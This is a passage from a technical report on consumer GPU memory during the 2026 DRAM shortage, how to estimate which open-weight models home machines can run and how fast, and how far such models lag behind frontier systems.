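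Contract prices, which manufacturers negotiate with large buyers, rose 93% to 98% for conventional DRAM in the first quarter of 2026, according to DRAMeXchange. TrendForce forecast a further rise of 58% to 63% in the second quarter. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives estimates of 13% to 18% for the third quarter and 10% to 15% for the fourth. Compounded, these increases would put prices at the end of 2026 at about four times their level a year earlier.

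Graphics memory has become scarce even though demand from gamers is weak. Suppliers moved production to other kinds of DRAM, according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), and graphics memory prices rose with the rest. 蘇 (2026) reported in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that by October AI chips were driving most of the demand for GDDR7, the newest graphics memory. Some PC brands were going back to the older GDDR6 to save money while suppliers were phasing it out.

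Forecasters disagree about how long the shortage will last. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects smaller price rises in each quarter of 2027, totalling 8% to 31% over the year. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. A week later, TrendForce expected supply to stay tight throughout 2027, with prices perhaps flat in the second half, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) is the most pessimistic, citing industry sources who expect the leading manufacturers to supply 30% to 50% less for two to three quarters. Even the optimistic forecasts have prices levelling off at about four times their starting level, so cheap graphics memory before 2028 looks unlikely.

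### Memory per new card

More memory per card could offset lower sales, but the shortage has delayed this too. Nvidia had planned "Super" versions of its RTX 50 cards with 50% more memory. PC Gamer's *Nvidia reportedly won't release any new RTX graphics cards this year* mentions rumours of 18 gigabytes for the RTX 5070 Super and 24 for a version of the RTX 5080. Heise's *Nvidia Graphics Cards* reports that the Super cards won't appear in 2026, that a 2027 launch is doubtful, and that the next generation of gaming cards is unlikely before the summer of 2028. HotHardware's *NVIDIA May Push Back Launch Of RTX 50 Super* quotes a report in The Information that the delay happened because Nvidia put memory for its AI chips first.

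The delay has little effect on total memory. Ten million cards with 6 extra gigabytes each would have added 0.06 billion gigabytes, about 3% of the total. It has more effect on how many people can run larger models, because a card with 18 or 24 gigabytes can hold models that a 12-gigabyte card can't. IDC, a market research firm, expects the shortage to push AI work from personal devices back to the cloud until memory becomes plentiful again.

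Computers with unified memory are another source of growth, though the available sales figures don't yet show it. *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (Peddie, 2026) reports that shipments of integrated GPUs fell 3% in the third quarter of 2026. That count includes ordinary PCs, so it could hide growth among computers with fast unified memory. Macs also need DRAM, and EconoTimes cites a Korean newspaper report that Apple was close to a multiyear supply deal with Samsung starting in 2027. Such a deal would leave Apple better protected from the shortage than smaller computer makers.

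Laptop GPU shipments are probably falling faster than desktop card shipments. Shipments of all discrete GPUs for PCs fell 11% in the year to the third quarter, according to Peddie, while desktop cards fell 6.6%, so laptop GPUs must have fallen by more than 11%.

### Three scenarios to 2030

The scenarios cover desktop cards, for which the data are best, and start with 1.8 billion gigabytes of memory at the end of 2026. In the middle scenario, sales follow Jon Peddie Research's forecast to 2028 and then level off, and memory per card rises once a new generation goes on sale. In the low scenario, sales keep falling and memory per card never recovers. In the high scenario, sales stay at their 2025 level and cards with more memory arrive in 2028.

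| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards shipped in 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030 (millions) | 39, 34, 29, 25 | 39, 34, 34, 34 | 45 every year |
| Memory per new card in those years (GB) | 12 every year | 12, 12, 14, 16 | 12, 15, 18, 20 |
| Share of memory lost each year | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Memory in use at the end of 2030 (billion GB) | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Average growth per year | none | 8% | 20% |

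Even in the low scenario, which combines falling sales with fast retirement, the total memory of desktop cards ends where it began, so a large fall by 2030 is unlikely. Growth of more than 20% a year is also unlikely, because it would require rising sales or cards with much more memory during a shortage.

To find out which input matters most, an analyst can start from the middle scenario and change one input at a time.

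| Input changed | From | To | Memory in 2030 (billion GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory in use at the start | 1.2 billion GB | 2.76 billion GB | 2.2 to 3.0 |
| Share lost each year | 20% | 10% | 2.2 to 2.8 |
| Cards shipped | low scenario | high scenario | 2.3 to 2.9 |
| Memory per new card | low scenario | high scenario | 2.3 to 2.8 |

The 2030 projection depends most on the estimate of how much memory is in use today. Uncertainty in that estimate widens the result by about 0.8 billion gigabytes, compared with about 0.65 billion each for retirements and sales and 0.5 billion for memory per card. Better data on cards now in use would therefore improve the projection more than a better sales forecast. The starting estimate matters less as old cards go out of use, so the other inputs would matter more in a projection to 2035.

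The same equation can be applied to laptops and Macs, though the data are weaker. If each year 15 million laptop GPUs with 8 gigabytes and 20 million Macs with 12 gigabytes available to a model are sold, and 15% of the old memory goes out of use, laptop GPUs would hold about 0.7 billion gigabytes in 2030 and Macs about 1.3 billion. Adding the middle scenario for desktop cards brings the total to about 4.4 billion gigabytes, up from 3.3 billion. The Mac figure is a guess because Apple doesn't publish unit sales.

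### How long unrestricted cards would stay in use

If every card sold from today had a built-in restriction on what it may run, cards already sold would still lack it. Setting new units to zero in the stock-and-flow equation shows how much of today's unrestricted memory would remain.

| Retirement assumption | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 73% | 59% | 35% |
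| 15% a year | 61% | 44% | 20% |
| 20% a year | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| A tenth of the original number each year, after two full years | 61% | 38% | 2% |

If 15% were retired each year, 44% of the 1.8 billion gigabytes, or 0.8 billion, would still be in use after five years. The number of desktop cards with 16 gigabytes or more would fall from 36 million to about 16 million, and the number with at least 24 gigabytes from 5 million to about 2 million.

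The last row uses the rule from the shipments method, which removes cards according to their age. Its result matches the 15% rate after three years and is close after five, but after ten years the two differ by a factor of ten. The three-year and five-year figures are therefore fairly reliable, while the ten-year figure depends almost entirely on how long the last old cards survive.

The real shares would probably be higher than those in the table. Cards with the most memory tend to be recent, and under the age-based rule, 54% of the memory sold in 2025 and 2026 would still be in use after five years. A restriction would also make unrestricted cards more valuable, so owners would have more reason to repair and resell them.

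Buyers could also stock up before a restriction took effect, much as they did in 2026 when they expected price rises. Even without such a rush, a year's delay between announcement and enforcement would add about 0.5 billion gigabytes of unrestricted memory to the market.

### Comparing with data centres

Data-centre capacity is growing much faster. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth shows signs of having slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only be a pause between chip generations. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the Google TPU chips shipped by Google's partner Broadcom doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third.

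Spending on high-bandwidth memory has also grown. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, growing about 2.4-fold a year. The quarterly figures are uncertain. The annual totals, which Epoch AI trusts more, roughly doubled from $18 billion to $35 billion.

Such growth can't continue for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. If the total sold kept growing 2.5 times a year, it would reach 2 billion by the end of 2030. At an H100's 700 watts each, those chips would use nearly three times as much electricity as the United States does now. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but probably not by enough to sustain that growth.

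Even if data-centre memory grew much more slowly, by 50% a year, it would rise from 3.5 billion gigabytes to about 27 billion after five years. The unrestricted desktop cards still in use would then hold about 3% as much memory.

Fast growth also means that a restriction on new chips would cover most data-centre capacity much sooner than most desktop-card memory. With data-centre capacity multiplying by 2.5 each year, chips sold under the restriction would make up about 60% of it after one year and 94% after three. In the middle scenario for desktop cards, the restriction would cover 23% of the memory after one year and 51% after three.

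## Working out which models a consumer machine can run

A count of cards by memory size is useful only if the reader knows which models a card of each size can run. Two short calculations mostly answer this, using figures that model developers and chip makers publish. One gives the memory a model needs, and the other gives the highest speed at which a machine can generate text with that model.

### How much memory a model needs

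Memory needed = weights × bits per weight ÷ 8 + cache + overhead

A model's size in gigabytes is its number of weights in billions times the bits per weight, divided by eight to turn bits into bytes. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from April 2026, takes 55.6 gigabytes as released (Willison, *Qwen3.6-27B*, 2026). At 16 bits per weight, that means 27.8 billion weights. At exactly 4 bits they would take 13.9 gigabytes, but the 4-bit file Willison downloaded took 16.8, or 4.8 bits per weight. Files labeled 4-bit are larger than the label implies because they also hold scaling numbers and store some parts of the model in more bits. For this common format, 0.6 gigabytes per billion weights is a better estimate than 0.5.

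The cache grows with the length of the text. A model uses earlier tokens whenever it predicts the next one. To avoid reprocessing those tokens each time, the software stores pairs of short lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in every layer, or processing stage, of the model. Each layer stores one pair per token for each key-value head.

Cache = tokens × layers × 2 × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

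The first worked case is Muse Glimmer, a dense model that Meta released in August 2026 for home computers. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* lists 29.6 billion weights, including about 1.8 billion for handling images, and a 4-bit version of the text model that takes up 16.8 gigabytes. The model has 52 layers, 2 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, so each token adds 512 numbers per layer to the cache, or 1,024 bytes at 16 bits. It officially supports up to 131,072 tokens of text, about 98,000 English words. If every layer stored all of them, the cache would take 7 gigabytes. But three of every four layers look back only 2,048 tokens, which cuts the cache to 1.8 gigabytes.

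A model with the same 52 layers but 32 key-value heads and no such limit would need a 112-gigabyte cache for the same text. An analyst therefore can't estimate the size of the cache from the number of weights and has to look up the model's design.

Overhead covers the program's working memory and whatever the card uses to drive the screen. One to two gigabytes is a reasonable allowance. A "24 GB" card can hold slightly more than 24 GB of files, because it has 24,576 binary megabytes, or 25.8 billion bytes, while file sizes usually come in decimal gigabytes.

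Muse Glimmer needs 16.8 gigabytes for weights, 1.8 for the cache of one full-length conversation and about 1.5 for overhead. The total, 20.1 gigabytes, fits on a 24-gigabyte card and leaves room for the 1.4-gigabyte image component. Four full-length conversations at once would need 7.3 gigabytes of cache and just about fill the card. For 32-gigabyte cards, Meta offers a higher-quality 19.7-gigabyte file.

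### What quantization costs in quality

Quantization rounds the weights. In its simplest 4-bit format, llama.cpp, a program many people use to run models at home, stores one scale for each group of 32 weights and replaces each weight with a whole number from −8 to 7. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.0337 becomes 3, and the program later reads it as 0.03. Each extra bit roughly halves the gaps between available values, which cuts the average squared error to about a quarter.

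*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) measured how 13 such formats affect Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. The average in the table covers five tests of mathematics, common sense, following instructions, general knowledge and truthfulness.

| Format | File size | Average score | Maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (original) | 16.1 GB | 69.47 | 77.63 |
| 8 bits | 8.5 GB | 69.41 | 77.48 |
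| 4 bits (the format Willison used) | 4.9 GB | 69.15 | 77.41 |
| 3 bits, largest version | 4.3 GB | 68.78 | 74.07 |
| 3 bits, smallest version | 3.7 GB | 65.49 | 68.31 |

Going from 16 bits to 4 lowers scores by a third of a point on average, which is too little to distinguish from noise. The smallest 3-bit version saves another 1.2 gigabytes but loses nine points on maths.

Models that reason at length before answering are more sensitive to quantization, because a small error early on can throw off everything after it. Lian, Krichene and colleagues tested three of them at 4 and 3 bits in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026). The largest has 30 billion weights. At 4 bits, its average score on reasoning tests ranged from 0.7 points worse than the original to 2.5 points better, depending on the method. The tests had at most 100 questions each, so this is no measurable loss. At 3 bits the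 method mattered much more, and the average score fell by 0.1 to 10.4 points. A model with 4 billion weights lost up to 26.8 points.

Quantized models also tended to reason for longer before answering. The 30-billion-weight model's reasoning grew by 4% to 14% at 4 bits with the better methods, and by 19% to 60% at 3 bits. The longer reasoning can cancel the gain in speed. On one test, the 4-billion-weight model wrote each token faster at 4 bits than at 16, but took 292 seconds in total compared with 285.

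At 2 bits, the loss in accuracy depends heavily on the task. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, found that Qwen3-32B's score fell only from 94.8 to 94.4 on easy science questions, but from 93 to 65 on a set of hard maths problems and from 70 to 17 on a 2026 mathematics competition. The 8-billion-weight version fell from 92 to 17 on the same hard maths problems. In many of the failures, the model repeated itself until it ran out of space. Detecting these loops brought the smaller model back up to 74, but part of the remedy was to start again with the 16-bit model, which isn't possible for someone who chose 2 bits because the 16-bit model didn't fit in memory.

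The evidence on agents is mixed. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave four coding models 115 programming-contest problems and found no statistically significant loss at 4 bits. The largest drop, from 13.9% to 10.7% of problems solved, fell just short of significance. But one small model solved problems differently after quantization. At 16 bits it got 17 right without testing its code. When quantized to 4 bits with one method, it got none right that way but made up for this by running its programs and revising them. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a study by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit models lost 1% to 3% on planning workflows and using tools, but 10% to 15% on realistic applications.

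Meta reports an average loss of 1.0% across 15 benchmarks for its 16.8-gigabyte file and 0.2% for the 19.7-gigabyte one. Four bits is therefore a sensible default for estimating what a machine can run, though some doubt remains about long tasks. The calculations below use 0.6 gigabytes per billion weights unless otherwise stated.

### How fast a machine writes

Highest writing speed = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

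For a dense model, the bytes read per token equal the size of the file. Baseten's *Local Inference* gives Nvidia's RTX 5090 a bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second. Divided by Muse Glimmer's 16.8 gigabytes, that bandwidth allows at most 107 tokens per second. Meta measured 74.9.

The same check works on other machines. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* gives a bandwidth of 546 gigabytes per second for Apple's Mac Studio, which matches the M4 Max chip that Meta tested. Tokenfeed, a news site, puts Apple's M5 laptop chip at around 600. The RTX 3090, a 24-gigabyte card from 2020, has a bandwidth of 936 gigabytes per second. In *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting*, Bartlett (2026) measured about 44 tokens per second on it with a 27-billion-weight model, which should also take about 16.8 gigabytes.

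| Machine | Bandwidth | Highest speed by formula | Measured speed | Measured ÷ formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 1,792 GB/s | 107 tokens/s | 74.9 tokens/s | 70% |
| RTX 3090 | 936 GB/s | 56 tokens/s | 44 tokens/s | 79% |
| Apple M5 Max | about 600 GB/s | 36 tokens/s | 26.6 tokens/s | 74% |
| Apple M4 Max | 546 GB/s | 33 tokens/s | 23.7 tokens/s | 73% |

For dense models, 70% to 80% of the formula's result is a good estimate. The machine also has to read the cache for each token, so Muse Glimmer would generate tokens up to about 10% more slowly at the end of a very long text.

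Speculative decoding can exceed the formula's speed limit. A much smaller model guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass through its weights. For Muse Glimmer, Meta supplies a 1.6-gigabyte drafting model that guesses 16 tokens at a time. It raised the average speed on the RTX 5090 to 233 tokens per second, about twice the formula's limit. On the two Macs the gain was only 1.5 to 1.9 times, probably because checking the guesses takes arithmetic, which Macs do more slowly.

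### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. All the weights still have to be stored, but the chip reads only a small share of them for each token.

The second worked case is Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released on 4 December 2026. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for local use. The model has about 35 billion main weights, of which about 3.8 billion are active for each token, according to Faisal's *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* (2026). Each token passes through 8 of 256 experts and one expert that all tokens share. Another 20.5 billion weights form a lookup table for short sequences of tokens. The "35B" in the name excludes these, and the model's page from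 Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 57 billion weights in all.

The main weights take about 21 gigabytes, which leaves just under 5 gigabytes on a 24-gigabyte card for cache and overhead. The lookup table would add another 20 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, but each token uses very little of it, so it can be stored outside the card's memory. RigBase's *2x RTX 3090* (2026) lists a home computer that reads the table from disk, splits the rest of the model between two RTX 3090s and generates 163.8 tokens per second.

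Generating each token requires reading 3.8 billion weights, or 2.3 gigabytes, compared with 16.8 gigabytes for Muse Glimmer. By the formula, one RTX 3090 could generate about 400 tokens per second, but measured speeds are far lower. Intelligibberish (2026), a small website that reviews open models, reports 112 tokens per second on that card for this model's predecessor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When each read is so short, arithmetic and the software's fixed delays take up most of the time.

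Faster memory therefore helps these models less. Dilmegani's *DGX Spark alternatives* compares published speeds for GPT-OSS 20B, a small mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI. The RTX 5090 has 6.6 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of unified memory, but it ran the model only 3.4 times as fast, at 205 tokens per second against 61. On a fast card, a quarter of the formula's result is a safer estimate for a small mixture-of-experts model. That is still 2.5 times the speed of a dense model of similar size on the same RTX 3090.

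### Using ordinary memory as well

A model that doesn't fit on the card can keep some of its weights in the computer's main memory, a technique known as offloading. The time per token is then the sum of two reads:

Seconds per token = gigabytes read from the card ÷ card bandwidth + gigabytes read from main memory ÷ main-memory bandwidth

The test computer in Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* has 64 gigabytes of DDR5-5200, which it can read over two channels at 83 gigabytes per second at best. An RTX 5070 has 12 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 672 gigabytes per second. If 10 gigabytes of Muse Glimmer are on that card and 6.8 are in main memory, reading the card's share takes 15 milliseconds per token and reading the rest takes 82. With 40% of its weights off the card, the model therefore generates about 10 tokens per second, compared with 40 if all of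 it were on a card with the same memory speed.

Offloading slows mixture-of-experts models less. With 10 gigabytes of Qwen4-35B-A3B's main weights on the same card and 11 gigabytes in main memory, each token needs only about 1.2 gigabytes from main memory, and the formula gives about 60 tokens per second. Intelligibberish reports similar measured speeds of 47 to 51 tokens per second for the model's predecessor on an RTX 5060 Ti, whose 16 gigabytes cannot hold the whole model at 4 bits.

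Larger models can run this way too. *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next in Strata on an RTX 4090* (Ganglani, 2026) describes a setup for a model with 125 billion weights, which would take about 75 gigabytes at 4 bits. A 24-gigabyte card can hold less than a third of that. The blog post reports a speed of about 100 tokens per second, provided the main memory is fast enough. Because the figure comes from one person's setup guide, it is best treated as an upper limit for a well-equipped gaming PC.

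### The largest open-weight models

The third case is a model with close to a trillion weights. A trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes at exactly 4 bits each, and about 600 in the common 4-bit format. No gaming card has more than 32 gigabytes of memory.

One option is a computer with a very large unified memory. Baseten prices an Apple M3 Ultra with 512 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 819 gigabytes per second at $10,000, and llmspeed's *How fast will your local model feel?* lists a newer Mac Studio with the same amount of memory. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, reports that the Chinese model GLM 5.2 has 744 billion weights, 40 billion of them active per token. It would fit, taking about 450 gigabytes. Each token reads 24 gigabytes, so the formula gives a maximum of 34 tokens per second on the M3 Ultra, and 20 or a little more is plausible in practice. A model with a trillion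 weights would fit only at 4 bits per weight or fewer, and at exactly 4 bits it would leave little room to spare. For GLM 5.2, Osman suggests either Nvidia's DGX Station workstation or a server with eight 96-gigabyte RTX PRO 6000 cards.

Offloading is cheaper if the owner already has the memory. Intelligibberish's *Open-Weight LLM Showdown Week 6* (2026) reports that GLM-5, an earlier model of the same size, runs on a 24-gigabyte card with 300 gigabytes of main memory when stored at a nominal 2 bits, but at fewer than 10 tokens per second. This matches the formula. Storing 744 billion weights in 300 gigabytes takes about 3.2 bits each, so the 40 billion active weights take 16 gigabytes. An ordinary PC would need nearly a fifth of a second to read them from main memory, so it would generate about 5 tokens per second.

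Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026) reports much higher speeds. The company ran DeepSeek's 748-billion-weight, 510-gigabyte model on a single 24-gigabyte gaming card and averaged 42.8 tokens per second over 18 prose and coding requests. The title is a little misleading, because the card held less than 5% of the model. The other weights took up about 500 gigabytes of main memory in a machine with an AMD EPYC server processor, which has 12 memory channels, compared with two in a gaming PC. Few gamers own a similar machine, and the 2026 memory shortage has made that much DRAM expensive.

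The remaining option is to link several machines. Home computers are usually linked by dividing the model by layers, so that the first machine processes the early layers and sends its result to the next. For Muse Glimmer, the result is 6,656 numbers per token, or 13 kilobytes. An ordinary gigabit network cable carries that in a tenth of a millisecond, so it hardly slows text generation. Only one machine works on a token at a time, so adding machines adds memory but not speed. Reading a 131,072-token document would require sending 1.7 gigabytes across the cable, which takes 14 seconds.

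Splitting every layer across chips lets the chips work at the same time, but they must exchange results many times per token. The two RTX 3090s on RigBase worked this way, in one computer with a direct bridge between them.

Gaming cards pooled across many homes are a poor substitute for a server, because the delay in sending data between homes over the internet limits their speed. Holding DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at its release size would take about 24 cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. If each hop took 20 milliseconds, a token would need almost half a second to pass through all of them, so by this calculation the model would produce about 2 tokens per second. Speculative decoding could improve on that speed, but the whole chain would still stop if any owner turned off their computer.

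### Where estimates go wrong

Many estimates of which models a machine can run are based on its memory capacity and leave out bandwidth. The DGX Spark and AMD's Ryzen AI Halo both have 128 gigabytes of unified memory, and StorageReview lists them at about $4,700 and $3,999 respectively. A dense model with 128 billion weights takes 77 gigabytes, so it fits easily on either. But the Spark reads only 273 gigabytes per second, which limits it to 3.5 tokens per second before any other losses. Tom's Hardware's review of the Spark found that both types of machine seemed to struggle even with a dense 27-billion-weight model. Both machines suit large mixture-of-experts models much better.

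Estimates for long texts can go wrong by leaving out the cache or, less obviously, the time a machine needs to read the text before it writes anything. Reading, like training, depends mainly on arithmetic speed. Bartlett's RTX 3090 read a prompt at 1,540 tokens per second, 35 times as fast as it wrote. Signal65's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo First Look* measured 274 tokens per second for the Halo and 806 for the Spark with Qwen3.6-27B. At those rates, a 100,000-token prompt takes about one minute on the RTX 3090, two on the Spark and six on the Halo. Axel Labs' machine took 197 seconds to read a 128,000-token log and three seconds to write its answer.

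Anyone testing a model at home should also check how much text it can handle per request. Meta warns that the llama.cpp server divides the total context between simultaneous requests, so a setting of 131,072 tokens with four slots gives each request 32,768. If the model's reasoning uses all of that, the request ends without an answer or an error message. The evaluator then records a wrong answer, and the model looks less capable than it is.

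The third mistake is to rely on published peak speeds. NVIDIA advertises 20,000 tokens per second on a single GPU for Muse Glimmer, 267 times what Meta measured on an RTX 5090. Even a B200 data-centre chip, with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, could read the model's 16.8-gigabyte file only 476 times a second. Reaching 20,000 would require at least 42 tokens per read, so the figure almost certainly adds up the output for many users at once. Axel Labs' own video shows 78.8 tokens per second for a single drawing written in code, but the average of 42.8 over 18 requests is a better guide.

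### What fits on each size of machine

The table counts a model as usable if it is stored at about 4 bits per weight, leaves room for a few tens of thousands of tokens of text and generates at least 10 tokens per second. That speed is roughly twice as fast as most people read, but slow for an agent that writes long programs. The speeds marked "calculated" are 70% of the formula's result for the slower and faster current cards of each size. The shares come from the estimate of 180 million desktop cards in use and the November 2026 Steam figures.

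| Memory | Largest usable model | Writing speed (tokens/s) | Desktop cards with at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | dense, 8 to 10 billion weights | 40 to 65 (calculated, 8 billion) | about 76%, or 137 million |
| 12 GB | dense, about 15 billion | 30 to 55 (calculated, 14 billion) | about 41%, or 74 million |
| 16 GB | dense, about 22 billion | 25 to 50 (calculated) | about 20%, or 36 million |
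| 24 GB | dense, 30 to 35 billion; mixture-of-experts, 35 billion | 44 (dense, 27 billion); 112 (mixture-of-experts) | about 3%, or 5 million |
| 32 GB | dense, about 50 billion | about 40 (calculated); 75 for a 30-billion model | about 0.4%, or 0.7 million |
| 24 GB card plus 64 GB or more of main memory | mixture-of-experts, about 125 billion | up to about 100 | some of the 5 million |
| 128 GB unified | mixture-of-experts, about 180 billion | about 11 for a dense 30-billion model (calculated) | not a desktop card; no public count |
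| 512 GB unified | mixture-of-experts, about 800 billion | about 20 for GLM 5.2 (calculated) | not a desktop card; no public count |

Most laptop GPUs belong in the first row or just below it. Some PCs with only a built-in GPU can also run a small model. In *Llama-bench on some consumer-grade AI hardware*, Majid measured 6.7 and 21 tokens per second on two such machines running a 7.5-billion-weight model.

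The share of cards that can run a model depends heavily on whether the analyst allows offloading, which means keeping part of the model in the computer's main memory. About 5 million desktop cards can hold a 35-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model on their own. With offloading, the 36 million cards with 16 gigabytes or more can run it, and probably many of the 12-gigabyte cards too, as long as the computer has about 16 gigabytes of main memory to spare.

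## Judging what locally run models can do

The fact that a 35-billion-weight model fits on a 24-gigabyte card doesn't show what the model can do. Analysts usually describe a model's ability by how long it lags behind the frontier, meaning the best models available anywhere at a given date. Nearly all frontier models are closed, which means that companies keep the weights private and sell access to the models. If a home computer lags by ten months, its owner can run a model roughly as good as the best one available ten months ago.

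### How analysts measure the lag

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post from spring 2026, sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and records when the first closed model and the first open-weight model passed each one. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 passed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

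This lag is the age of the closed models that open-weight models have just matched. Policymakers more often want to know when open-weight models will match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until it happens. Using a past lag as a forecast assumes that the lag will stay the same.

The lag also depends on which models count. The best open-weight models are too large for a gaming card, and the best model that fits on one is further behind. Applying the lag for open-weight models of any size to gaming PCs therefore overstates what those PCs can do.

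### The best model on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best model a single top gaming card could run matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier, depending on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | questions on a wide range of subjects | 7.3 months |
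| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a combined score that includes the two tests above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | which model's answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI first calculated the largest model that would fit on one card at 4 bits per weight, with room for 8,000 tokens of text. The limit was 28 billion weights while the RTX 4090 was Nvidia's top gaming card, and 40 billion once the RTX 5090 replaced it. Epoch AI then fitted one straight line to the best scores of models under the limit and another to the frontier's scores, and averaged the distance between them. Individual models show a similar gap. EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier, and GPT-5 scored 85% a few weeks later.

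The three shorter lags are not independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes both of the question tests. LM Arena, which has no answer key for a model to memorise, gives the longest lag. This fits Epoch AI's warning that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. On LM Arena, though, the one-card models were catching up, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

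Epoch AI's size limits now look conservative. Epoch AI set aside about 7 gigabytes for the cache of an 8,000-token text, while Meta's Muse Glimmer needs 1.8 gigabytes for a text 16 times as long. It also left out models that run partly from the computer's main memory, and including them would probably shorten the lag a little.

Epoch AI does not appear to have updated the one-card figure since. The best newer evidence is a single model in the data that Epoch AI published in May 2026 with its comparison of open and closed models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released on 25 February 2026, scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI lists it as the hosted version of a 35-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, which is small enough to fit on a 24-gigabyte card at 4 bits. Its score is between those of OpenAI's o1 (142.8), released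 in December 2024, and o3 (147.3), released in April 2025. Based on the release dates, the model was 10 to 14 months behind the frontier.

This is only one model, and Epoch AI tested it on Alibaba's servers, not as a 4-bit file on a gaming card. Its score is also uncertain, with a range of 141 to 151. A score at the top of that range would be above GPT-5's 150.0 and would make the lag less than seven months. The result therefore doesn't show that the one-card lag has grown since 2025.

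### Open-weight models of any size

For its May 2026 comparison, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January to late May and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. This lenient test gave an average lag of four months, which rose to six when Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher central score.

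Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, in November 2025. On the same strict test, Qwen 3.5 Flash was at least ten months behind, so the best model that runs on one card trailed the frontier by several months more than the best open-weight model of any size.

Epoch AI has also published estimates for particular skills, listed together in its *Open-weight models*. The four figures below are for open-weight models of any size.

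| Published | What Epoch AI compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | ECI scores, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | ECI scores, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| September 2026 | answers about photos of furniture being assembled | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

Two other groups have estimated the lag in cyber capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Lyptus Research puts it at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before similar abilities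 become available without the same safeguards. For that purpose, the relevant lag is the one for models of any size, since a well-funded attacker can rent or buy a server.

Analysts disagree about whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is closing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They conclude that this time halves with every era, but their figures show a smaller fall between the last two, from 8.5 months for reasoning models to 4.8 and 6 months for agents. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Both can be right, because open-weight models can match the first model of each era sooner and still fall further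 behind the newest ones. Leading closed developers now release models much more often, so by the time an open-weight model catches up with one, several newer ones may be on sale.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record ECI score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method that month, so subtracting a May score from a November score may give a misleading gap. Anyone extending these comparisons with newer scores should check how the index was calculated.

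### Why the real lag may be longer

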